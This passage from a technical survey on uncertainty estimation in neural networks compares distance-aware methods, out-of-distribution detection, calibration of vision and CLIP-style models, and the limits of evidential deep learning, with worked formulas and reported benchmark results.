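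Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates and σ sets the length scale. The network predicts the class with the highest K_c, and a low maximum K_c indicates uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, K_c is 0.61 if the coordinates typically differ from the center by 0.1, and 0.01 if they differ by 0.3.

DUQ uses a gradient penalty instead of spectral normalization. The penalty keeps the gradient of the summed similarities with respect to the input close to length 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers say they can't fully explain the improvement, since the penalty doesn't prevent collapse at right angles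 to the gradient. For example, the function h = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 but ignores x₂.

DUQ's score also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because an ambiguous image can fall between two centers and be far from both. The software library *probly* (2026) therefore treats the score as total uncertainty, although Valdenegro-Toro lists it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues' **SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, in which two inputs with features h and h′ have similarity exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). At test time, it passes the features through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions and applies Bayesian linear regression, which gives a mean and a variance for each class score. It averages the softmax over scores drawn from these distributions, so a high variance makes the prediction less confident.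 In a test on requests to a chatbot with 150 services, SNGP detected requests outside those services with an AUROC of 0.969. The AUROC was 0.941 without spectral normalization and 0.897 for an ordinary network.

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), from the 2021 paper, is a form of deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a Gaussian process on its features. It summarizes the training set with a few learned reference points in feature space, only ten for CIFAR-10. At test time, the similarities between an input and these points determine the mean and variance of each class score. Far from all the points, the variance returns to its prior value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared two kinds of deep kernel learning with and without the distance constraint. Both kinds had an AUROC of 0.96 with the constraint, compared with 0.50 and 0.88 without it. But the unconstrained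 networks also lacked residual connections, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty) is the simplest of these methods. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. At test time, they add up the Gaussians' densities at the input's features, weighted by class frequency. A low total means high epistemic uncertainty. If the total is high, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

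The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers in the DUE and DDU papers, which both used wide residual networks.

| Method | DUE paper | DDU paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | 0.958 | not tested |
| DDU | not tested | 0.979 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.967 | 0.977 |

DDU thus matched an ensemble of five with about a fifth of the compute, but the test was easy because house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-O, a much harder set of unfamiliar images, DDU's AUROC was only 0.594. Disagreement within an ensemble of three scored lower, at 0.555.

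### How the uncertainty changes with more data

With an exact Gaussian process, uncertainty shrinks near the data and stays wide elsewhere by construction. Suppose N training examples all have the same features, the prior variance is 1, and the noise variance is also 1. At a distance r from those features, the posterior variance is

1 − exp(−r²) · N/(N + 1)

At r = 0 the variance is 1/(N + 1), the standard rate. At r = 1 it levels off at 0.63 as N grows, and at r = 3 it stays above 0.999. These limits come from the assumed length scale, not from the data. If the length scale were twice as long, the variance at r = 1 would level off at 0.22.

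SNGP's approximation loses this property. It has a fixed number of weights, so varied training data eventually determine all of them, and the variance falls everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training inputs. With 1,000 examples, SNGP's uncertainty was high in the gap, but with a million it was as low there as near the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both dataset sizes.

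DDU's fitted density does not depend directly on the number of training examples, since duplicating every example would leave the means and covariances unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues still found that the density of test images rose as they trained on larger subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset, while softmax entropy stayed about the same. That rise must come from changes in the features or in the estimated Gaussians, so it need not follow the 1/N rate.

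### Does distance predict mistakes?

A useful uncertainty estimate should also show which predictions are wrong. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), using corrupted CIFAR-10 images and simulated driving scenes. In the driving scenes, the weather and light change and the network labels every pixel. Here AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a correct one.

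| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 |

DDU did worst, and on the driving scenes it was worse than guessing. Its density doesn't depend on the prediction, so it can't distinguish an unusual scene that the network labels correctly from one it gets wrong. Mukhoti's team meant the density to be used with softmax entropy, so the test is somewhat unfair. Still, the driving result would be a problem for anyone relying on the density to decide when to trust that entropy. SNGP did better, probably because its uncertainty is part of its prediction. Postels and colleagues conclude that it consistently beat the entropy of an ordinary network, although it was marginally behind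 on the driving scenes.

*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in real driving footage. The test scenes came from London, the New Forest and Scotland, in order of increasing difference from the training data. From the London scenes to the New Forest scenes, feature-based methods became 5.4% worse at detecting errors, while a group of methods that included ensembles improved by 5% on average. From the New Forest to Scotland, the feature-based methods became another 27.3% worse, and the ensembles also got worse.

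Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the distance constraint on rotated digits and found no clear benefit for DUQ, SNGP or DDU. Stronger regularization did improve one method, which trains its features to reconstruct the input and does not constrain distances. They suspect the problem is that the Euclidean distance between images is a poor measure of how much their content differs. For example, shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible but leaves the pattern the same. A small tumor, though medically important, changes only a few pixels of a scan.

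Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favor a meaningful distance, because the upper bound limits sensitivity to trivial changes and the lower bound preserves important differences. But both bounds apply equally to every change of a given size, so they don't separate trivial changes from important ones. That distinction has to come from the architecture or the training data.

### Does large-scale pretraining remove the problem?

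Pretraining on many kinds of images can supply some of that information. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took vision transformers already trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labeled image collection, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. They then tried to detect images from CIFAR-10, which has similar but different classes. Their score was the Mahalanobis distance from the features to the nearest class mean μ_c,

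(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where Σ is the covariance of the features within classes. It counts a deviation as large if it is large relative to the usual variation in that direction.

The best previous AUROC on this task was about 0.85. A pretrained transformer with no distance constraint reached 0.955, close to the 0.96 the researchers scored when they tried the task themselves. For comparison, *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 0.778 for a variant of the score on a standard CIFAR-100 benchmark.

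Pretraining wasn't the only factor. A large pretrained ResNet was slightly more accurate than the transformer on CIFAR-100 (91.6% compared with 91.0%), but its AUROC was only 0.901. Using labels in pretraining also helped. Among transformers with about 89% accuracy, one pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.888 for one pretrained without them.

The transformer had probably learned about most CIFAR-10 classes before fine-tuning, because ImageNet-21k contains cars, ships and frogs. The result shows that it can tell these classes from the CIFAR-100 classes, but not that it would recognize something absent from both ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar. Fort and colleagues also didn't train a constrained version of the same transformer, so their results don't show whether a constraint would still help.

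Pretraining does not guarantee the upper bound on how far a small change to an input can move its features. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), small, deliberate changes to the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image cut its distance score under a large vision transformer from about 2,800 to about 600, well inside the range of familiar images.

Larger models may not be necessary for good distance scores. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that small language models distilled from larger ones detected out-of-scope requests about as well as the full-size models. What the features represent seems to matter more than model size. In the *MahaVar* experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the plain Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.814 for SCALE, a method that rescales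 the features and scores the resulting outputs. On ImageNet, however, adding the variation between classes to the distance gave the best results on all the test sets that resembled the training data and on two of the three that were very different from it.

### Separating scarce data from noisy labels

A large distance suggests collecting more data, but a prediction can also be unreliable because the labels near it are noisy. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, estimate both effects from one trained network. They use a linear approximation whose features φ(x) are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Let F be the sum of φφᵀ over the training examples, λ the strength of the weight penalty, and A = (F + λI)⁻¹. The two estimates of a prediction's variance are

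Ho = σ̂² φᵀ A F A φ

HeC3 = φᵀ A (Σᵢ uᵢ² φᵢφᵢᵀ) A φ

Ho uses the same noise variance, σ̂², for every input, so it varies only with how well the training data cover an input. HeC3 replaces σ̂² with uᵢ², the squared error on training example i when the model is fitted without that example, so HeC3 also varies with local noise.

Consider a model without a weight penalty that predicts the average label in each of three groups. The table gives approximate expected values.

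| Group | Examples | Noise variance | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Noisy | 100 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Scarce | 4 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

Both estimates are high for the scarce group, and the ratio distinguishes the noisy group from the rest. The variance in the noisy group is also epistemic, because more labels would average out the noise.

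Nodet and George tested this on images of digits and clothing by giving one kind of image random labels and removing another kind from the training data. The ratio identified test images of the noisy kind with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits and 0.99 for clothing. Ho identified the missing kind less well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. On CIFAR-10, HeC3 detected a ResNet's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.86, close to the 0.88 of an ensemble of ten. The gap was wider for a vision transformer, with AUROCs of 0.75 for HeC3 and 0.80 for the ensemble. The formulas were derived for regression, and the researchers have not yet measured how much error the linear approximation adds.

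The weight penalty may be one reason why missing data are harder to detect. If f is the amount of training data in some direction of feature space, that direction contributes σ̂²f/(f + λ)² to Ho. With λ = 1, the contribution is 0.25σ̂² at f = 1 but 0.01σ̂² at either f = 100 or f = 0.01. It is zero at f = 0 because Ho measures how much the prediction would vary between training sets, and where there are no data, the penalty sets the weight to zero every time. A Laplace approximation would instead give σ̂²/(f + λ), which is largest where data are absent.

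## Are large vision and image-text models well calibrated when the data shift?

A calibrated classifier's confidence gives the probability that its prediction is correct, whereas a distance score only ranks images by how unfamiliar they are. The best vision models since about 2020 are well calibrated on familiar photographs and lose calibration more slowly than older networks as the images change. Calibration varies more among image-text models such as CLIP, depending on their training data, and adapting these models to a task often makes them overconfident about classes outside that task.

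### How to compute calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It compares a classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives its top class, with how often that class is correct. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins. With n predictions in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

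Take 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% to 100% | 50 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 84% and accuracy is 77%, a difference of only 7 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. The two kinds of error don't cancel in the ECE, but the ECE also doesn't show which kind is more common.

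### One number to correct the confidence

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the top class gets a probability of 98% at T = 1. At T = 2 the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability falls to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled examples held out from training.

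The correct temperature T depends on how often the network is right at a given score gap. Suppose a network with a gap of 4 is right 88% of the time on clear photographs, so T = 2 is correct. If it is right only 73% of the time at the same gap on blurred photographs, it needs T = 4 there, and keeping T = 2 leaves it overconfident by 15 points. A temperature fitted on familiar data transfers only if the score gaps shrink as accuracy falls.

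### Why larger networks became overconfident

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to correct the miscalibration they had found in image classifiers of the time. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. Because these networks differ in many ways, Guo and colleagues also varied the depth and width of a ResNet separately, and ECE grew substantially with each.

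Guo and colleagues suggest that after a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence from 99% to 99.9% cuts the loss on a correct prediction from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. If the network becomes equally confident on new images, the loss on a mistake can rise from 4.6 to 6.9 nats. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log loss got worse. Less weight decay also worsened calibration. They did not claim to have shown causation.

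Temperature scaling cut the large ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections usually did no better on images, so most of the error was general overconfidence. But the test images came from the same source as the images used to fit the temperature, so these results don't show whether the correction works when the data shift.

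### Calibration on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested models on data that differed from their training data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption increased. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

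| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but much less than an ensemble did when the corruption was severe. It made calibration worse in another test, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by replacing some features with random values. The median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it.

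Extra capacity did not explain the ensemble's advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under moderate or severe shifts. But Abe and colleagues found that ensembles are no more robust to shifts than single networks, in either accuracy or calibration error. The two findings are compatible if ensembling improves calibration on both shifted and unshifted data and doubling a network's width does not.

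### Newer architectures change the trend

By 2021, the largest image classifiers had new architectures and much more pretraining. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Their calibration also declined more slowly as image corruption increased.

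Within most model families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But when the photographs were strongly corrupted, larger models were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling. This doesn't conflict with Guo and colleagues' result, because they tested only images like those in the training data.

The amount of pretraining data had little effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared convolutional networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a smaller network and 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4% for a larger one. Training for longer made these networks more accurate but worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues' explanation would predict. Minderer and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between model families mainly to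 architecture, though they did not isolate which part matters.

Small trends in ECE are hard to measure because binning adds error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 100 predictions in a bin, all with 70% confidence, chance alone makes the bin's accuracy differ from 70% by an average of 3.7 points. At 98% confidence, the average difference is only 1.1 points. Binning can therefore make more accurate models look better calibrated relative to less accurate ones, and using more bins increases this effect. In a set of convolutional networks, Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. Their comparison of model families also held for log loss and the Brier score, which don't use bins.

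### Scaling up in Plex

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a more consistent benefit from scale. They built vision transformers with about 22 million, 87 million and 325 million parameters and pretrained them on either ImageNet-21k or JFT, a private Google collection of up to 4 billion images. Each model included an efficient form of ensembling, in which the members share most of their weights, and a last layer that models noise in the labels.

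Average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 2.5% on three familiar datasets. Across those and six shifted datasets, calibration improved with each increase in model size, and models pretrained on JFT were better calibrated than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The architectural changes roughly halved calibration error and lowered it by about three points on the shifted data. For language classifiers, the method mattered more than size, since the medium-sized model with these changes was better calibrated on average than a large one without them.

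The disagreement about pretraining data may come from temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues saw no effect after fitting a temperature for each network, which removes overall overconfidence. Tran and colleagues evaluated models without this step, so the benefit they saw from pretraining could be largely a better overall level of confidence. The two studies also used different architectures, which could explain the disagreement instead, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

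A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so Tran and colleagues also measured this separation with AUROC. The largest vision model did best on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 89.2%, compared with 93.6% for the smallest. Pretraining loss predicted most of the models' other abilities well but both measures of calibration poorly.

### Probabilities from captions

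CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images using any list of classes, whereas a standard classifier has a fixed list. One of its networks turns an image into a vector and another does the same for text. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector. It multiplies these similarities by a constant called the logit scale to get the scores for the softmax.

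CLIP multiplies similarities by a logit scale of about 100, which is the reciprocal of a temperature. If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.25 to "wolf", the scores differ by 2 and "dog" gets a probability of 88%. With a scale of 50, it would get 73%. With the scale still at 100, adding 98 more captions, each with a similarity of 0.20, would lower the probability of "dog" from 88% to 82%. CLIP learns its scale while matching images to captions within large batches, so there is no reason to expect that scale to suit every list of classes.

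Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found it poorly calibrated across a range of datasets, captions and other settings. Much of this conflict comes from differences in training data. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Some of the CLIP models were trained on WIT, OpenAI's original dataset, and others on subsets of the open dataset LAION that contained 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs.

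Models trained on WIT and LAION formed separate groups in plots of calibration against accuracy. Among LAION models with similar accuracy, calibration varied with the subset used for training, and the ones trained on 80 million image-text pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. Calibration therefore depends on both the source and the amount of training data, and the earlier favorable result was based mainly on WIT models. ECE is unsigned, so we can't tell from it whether the worst models were too confident or too cautious.

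A temperature fitted on familiar images transfers better for image-text models than for ordinary classifiers. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tu, Deng and colleagues fitted temperatures for 35 image-text models on ImageNet photographs and tested them on similar photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. The models' average ECE fell to 5%, while that of ImageNet classifiers rose to 15%. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 also greatly improved calibration on the ImageNet renditions, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and its labels don't match ImageNet's. Fitting on 40 to 50 labeled images worked nearly as well as fitting on a full dataset.

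This makes the logit scale a less serious problem than it first appears, because a few dozen labels can correct it. This also suggests that a given similarity gap corresponds to roughly the same accuracy on photographs as on sketches, which must be true for a temperature to transfer between them.

### What tuning does to new classes

Adapting CLIP to a task can break that condition. The evidence on full fine-tuning is unclear. Tu and colleagues, comparing CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers, describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but they also report that both improved. Their follow-up, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), found that few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot versions. The pattern was clearer after temperature scaling, when zero-shot models were better calibrated than fine-tuned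 models of similar accuracy.

Prompt tuning changes less of the model, keeping both networks fixed and learning only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name, typically from 16 images per class. Researchers tune the prompt on some classes, called base classes, and test it on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) found that the common method CoOp makes CLIP overconfident on new classes. CoOp's loss function pushes the captions' vectors apart, and this carries over to captions for the new classes.

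With a logit scale of 100, small changes in similarity have large effects on confidence. If an image's similarities to two new classes differ by 0.01, the top class gets a probability of 73%. If tuning triples the difference to 0.03, the top class gets 95%, even if accuracy hasn't improved. Another method, KgCoOp, limits these changes, but accuracy on the base classes rises while confidence stays about the same, so the model is underconfident on those classes.

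No single temperature can correct both overconfidence on new classes and underconfidence on base classes. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) therefore adjusts the temperature according to how far the predicted label is from the base classes. Wang and colleagues instead change the tuning, penalizing movement in the vectors of labels drawn from a large vocabulary.

The problem persists in recent tests of the standard methods. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE on new classes of 12.5% for CoOp and 5.8% for MaPLe, which also tunes the image network's input. In *M-PFT* (2026), the average ECE on new classes rose from 4.4% for CLIP without tuning to 12.6% after CoOp. The paper's own method, which adds an angular margin to prompt tuning, had an ECE of about 2% under natural shifts in the images. On SigLIP, a successor to CLIP,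 it lowered the ECE on new classes from 4.3% to 3.7%.

So tuning doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, but you can't tell from accuracy alone whether it has. These results come from fairly small models with a fixed list of captions, so they are limited evidence about the largest multimodal systems.

### Models that answer in text

Many current multimodal models answer in words, so there is no list of classes to apply a softmax to. Researchers can instead ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, then sort the percentages into bins and compute ECE as before. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) has vision-language models reason through a question about an image or video, give an answer and then state their confidence in it.

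But the percentage is itself generated text, and nothing forces it to match the probability the model gave to its answer. It also covers several possible failures at once. A model that misreads a chart and then calculates correctly gives a wrong answer, as does one that reads the chart correctly and miscalculates. A shift to blurrier images would affect mainly the reading, while harder questions would affect mainly the calculation. A correction fitted on one mixture of failures may not suit another. Good calibration in CLIP is therefore weak evidence that a text-generating model's stated confidence will hold up under a shift. (Text-only models raise the same question, with more evidence, and a later section covers them.)

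### Calibrated averages and missing knowledge

Calibration is measured as an average over the test data, so it can change when the data shift even if the network does not. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about every scan and is right on 90% of scans from one hospital and 70% from another. On a test set with equal numbers from each, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On scans from the second hospital alone, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

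Low calibration error can be even more misleading when classes are imbalanced. About 10% of the comments in one of the datasets used for Plex are toxic. A classifier that called every comment harmless with 90% confidence would have almost no calibration error but would never find a toxic comment. Tran and colleagues therefore left toxicity data out of their average ECE.

Classes that were absent from training cause a different failure, because none of the labels the model can choose is correct. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

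A model can also be calibrated and still have high reducible loss, like the unigram model, which ignores context. In Khorasani and colleagues' artificial image world, more training data lowered both ECE and reducible loss, but at different rates.

Tran and colleagues compared Plex, their large model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with an ensemble of ResNets trained only on retinal scans. Plex had the lowest ECE, but it diagnosed 89.8% of familiar scans correctly, compared with 91.6% for the ensemble, and had a higher log loss. Pretraining on everyday photographs apparently did little to help it diagnose retinal scans.

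Comparing a model's predictions with several human labels per image comes closer to measuring what the model has left to learn. Tran and colleagues used the annotators' votes to estimate the true probabilities and computed the KL divergence from them to the model's prediction. Unlike ECE, this divergence is zero only if the prediction matches the votes on every image. Plex did better than the other single models on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10, so the architectural changes that improved its calibration did not always bring its predictions closer to human judgments. Votes are a reasonable estimate of the true probabilities when an image is ambiguous, but not when most annotators make the same mistake.

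When the retina models were applied to scans from another country, with different equipment and patients, their confidence became a poor guide to whether an individual diagnosis was correct. Beyond a certain point, sending more of the least certain scans to a doctor made the remaining diagnoses less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate. This happened because the models' confidence was too low for correct diagnoses and too high for wrong ones.

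## Can a network be trained to report its own epistemic uncertainty?

A single predicted probability doesn't show how much a network has left to learn, even when the network is well calibrated. Since 2018, researchers have tried to train networks to report this directly by outputting a second-order distribution (a distribution over probabilities) that is narrow where the network has learned a lot and wide where it hasn't. If this worked, one network could replace an ensemble. With the usual training objectives, it fails on familiar inputs because the width that minimizes the objective depends on a setting the researcher chooses, not on the amount of data. Methods that avoid this problem need something extra, such as several labels for the same input or several trained networks.

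### Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

For classification, the second-order distribution is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. With two classes and parameters a and b, the average probability of the first class is m = a/(a + b), and the standard deviation around it is √(m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1)). The parameters (1, 1) make every probability equally likely. Both (6, 6) and (501, 501) give an average probability of 50%, but their standard deviations are 0.139 and 0.016.

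The parameters also work as counts. A Bayesian who starts at (1, 1) adds 1 to the matching parameter after each coin toss, so 500 heads and 500 tails lead to (501, 501). Evidential networks imitate this by outputting a set of parameters for each input, where a larger total represents more evidence. Some researchers use that total to measure epistemic uncertainty, while others compute the mutual information between the class and the unknown probabilities.

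Evidential deep learning, the method that gave the family its name, minimizes squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, plus λ times the distribution's KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet. This penalty discourages narrow distributions. Prior networks, also from 2018, are instead trained to match a target Dirichlet for each example. For a familiar image, the target has a large number c, typically 100 or 1,000, added to the correct class's parameter. For unfamiliar images, which the researcher takes from another dataset, the target is uniform.

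The first prior networks were trained to minimize the KL divergence from the target to the prediction, which can make label noise look like epistemic uncertainty. If the label is decided by a fair coin and c = 100, the target is (101, 1) half the time and (1, 101) the other half. The Dirichlet distribution closest to this mixture has parameters of about (0.21, 0.21) and puts most of its probability near 0 and 1. Measured by mutual information, two-thirds of its total uncertainty is epistemic. A 2019 version reversed the divergence, which fixed this problem but not a more basic one.

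### Why more data leaves the width unchanged

Consider an objective that averages the log loss over the predicted distribution Q and adds the penalty. If the true class probabilities at some input are p₁ to p_K, and π stands for a possible set of probabilities, the expected objective is

E_Q[−Σₖ pₖ log πₖ] + λ KL(Q ‖ uniform)

Up to a constant, this equals λ times the KL divergence from Q to a distribution proportional to the product of the terms πₖ^(pₖ/λ). That distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters

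1 + pₖ/λ

The Q that minimizes the objective does not depend on the number of training examples. For two equally likely classes and λ = 0.1, it is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (6, 6), the same distribution a Bayesian would have after 1/λ = 10 examples. Its standard deviation is 0.139 whether the network is trained on a thousand examples or a billion, while a Bayesian's would be 0.016 after a thousand and 0.000016 after a billion.

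Changing λ changes both kinds of measured uncertainty. With unlimited data, the correct values for the same coin are 0 nats of epistemic uncertainty and 0.693 nats of aleatoric uncertainty.

| λ | Parameters | Standard deviation | Epistemic (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.553 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.139 | 0.040 | 0.653 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.688 |

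Shen, Ryu and colleagues proved in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) that many methods share this flaw. On familiar data, the reversed prior networks have the same optimum with c = 1/λ, as do three later methods, belief matching, PostNet and NatPN. The optimum of the squared-error version has no simple formula, but it is also fixed.

A large λ also distorts the forecast. With ten classes, λ = 0.1 and a label that is certain, the correct class gets a parameter of 11 out of a total of 20, so its predicted probability is 55%. This is a reason to choose a small λ, and Shen and colleagues used 0.0001 by default in their experiments. But with that value, the network assigns every familiar input evidence equivalent to 10,000 observations.

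Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, traced the flaw to how often the penalty is applied. Bayes' rule applies the prior once to the whole dataset, while these objectives apply the penalty to every example, so it grows as fast as the evidence. Setting λ = 1/N would give the Bayesian answer for a coin tossed N times, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the researcher would then be controlling the uncertainty through λ. This setting would also use the same N for every input, whether the training set contained a hundred thousand similar images or three.

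PostNet is designed to give each input its own count for each class. It multiplies N by the class's share of the data and by an estimated density of that class's examples at the input's features. The formula for the parameters therefore includes N, but the training objective still has its minimum at 1 + pₖ/λ. Training can cancel the effect of N by spreading the features out, which lowers the density.

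Removing the penalty trains the network to report no epistemic uncertainty. A belief split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 has an average log loss of 0.714 nats on either label, compared with 0.693 for a definite 0.5. Any spread raises the loss, so the distribution that minimizes it is a single point, even after ten tosses.

### Experiments with growing datasets

Shen and colleagues trained the reversed prior networks, belief matching, PostNet and NatPN on image datasets of increasing size. Accuracy improved, but epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed almost constant and never approached zero.

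A simulation by Bengs and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fitted second-order distributions to tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of these distributions, which is 9.97 bits for a uniform distribution and 0 for a single point.

| λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
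| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

For λ of 0.1 or more, the entropy clearly falls as the data grows. It depends almost entirely on the ratio N/λ. For example, 100 tosses at λ = 1 and 1,000 tosses at λ = 10 both give 8.2 bits. This would happen if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset, and calculating the entropy on that assumption reproduces most of these values. The simulation therefore shows that λ controls the amount of uncertainty, but it doesn't test the per-example penalty that the paper criticizes. Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the paper's proofs, and one of its theorems no longer holds once they are corrected. Their own formula restores the main conclusion, since the width stays above zero for every positive λ.

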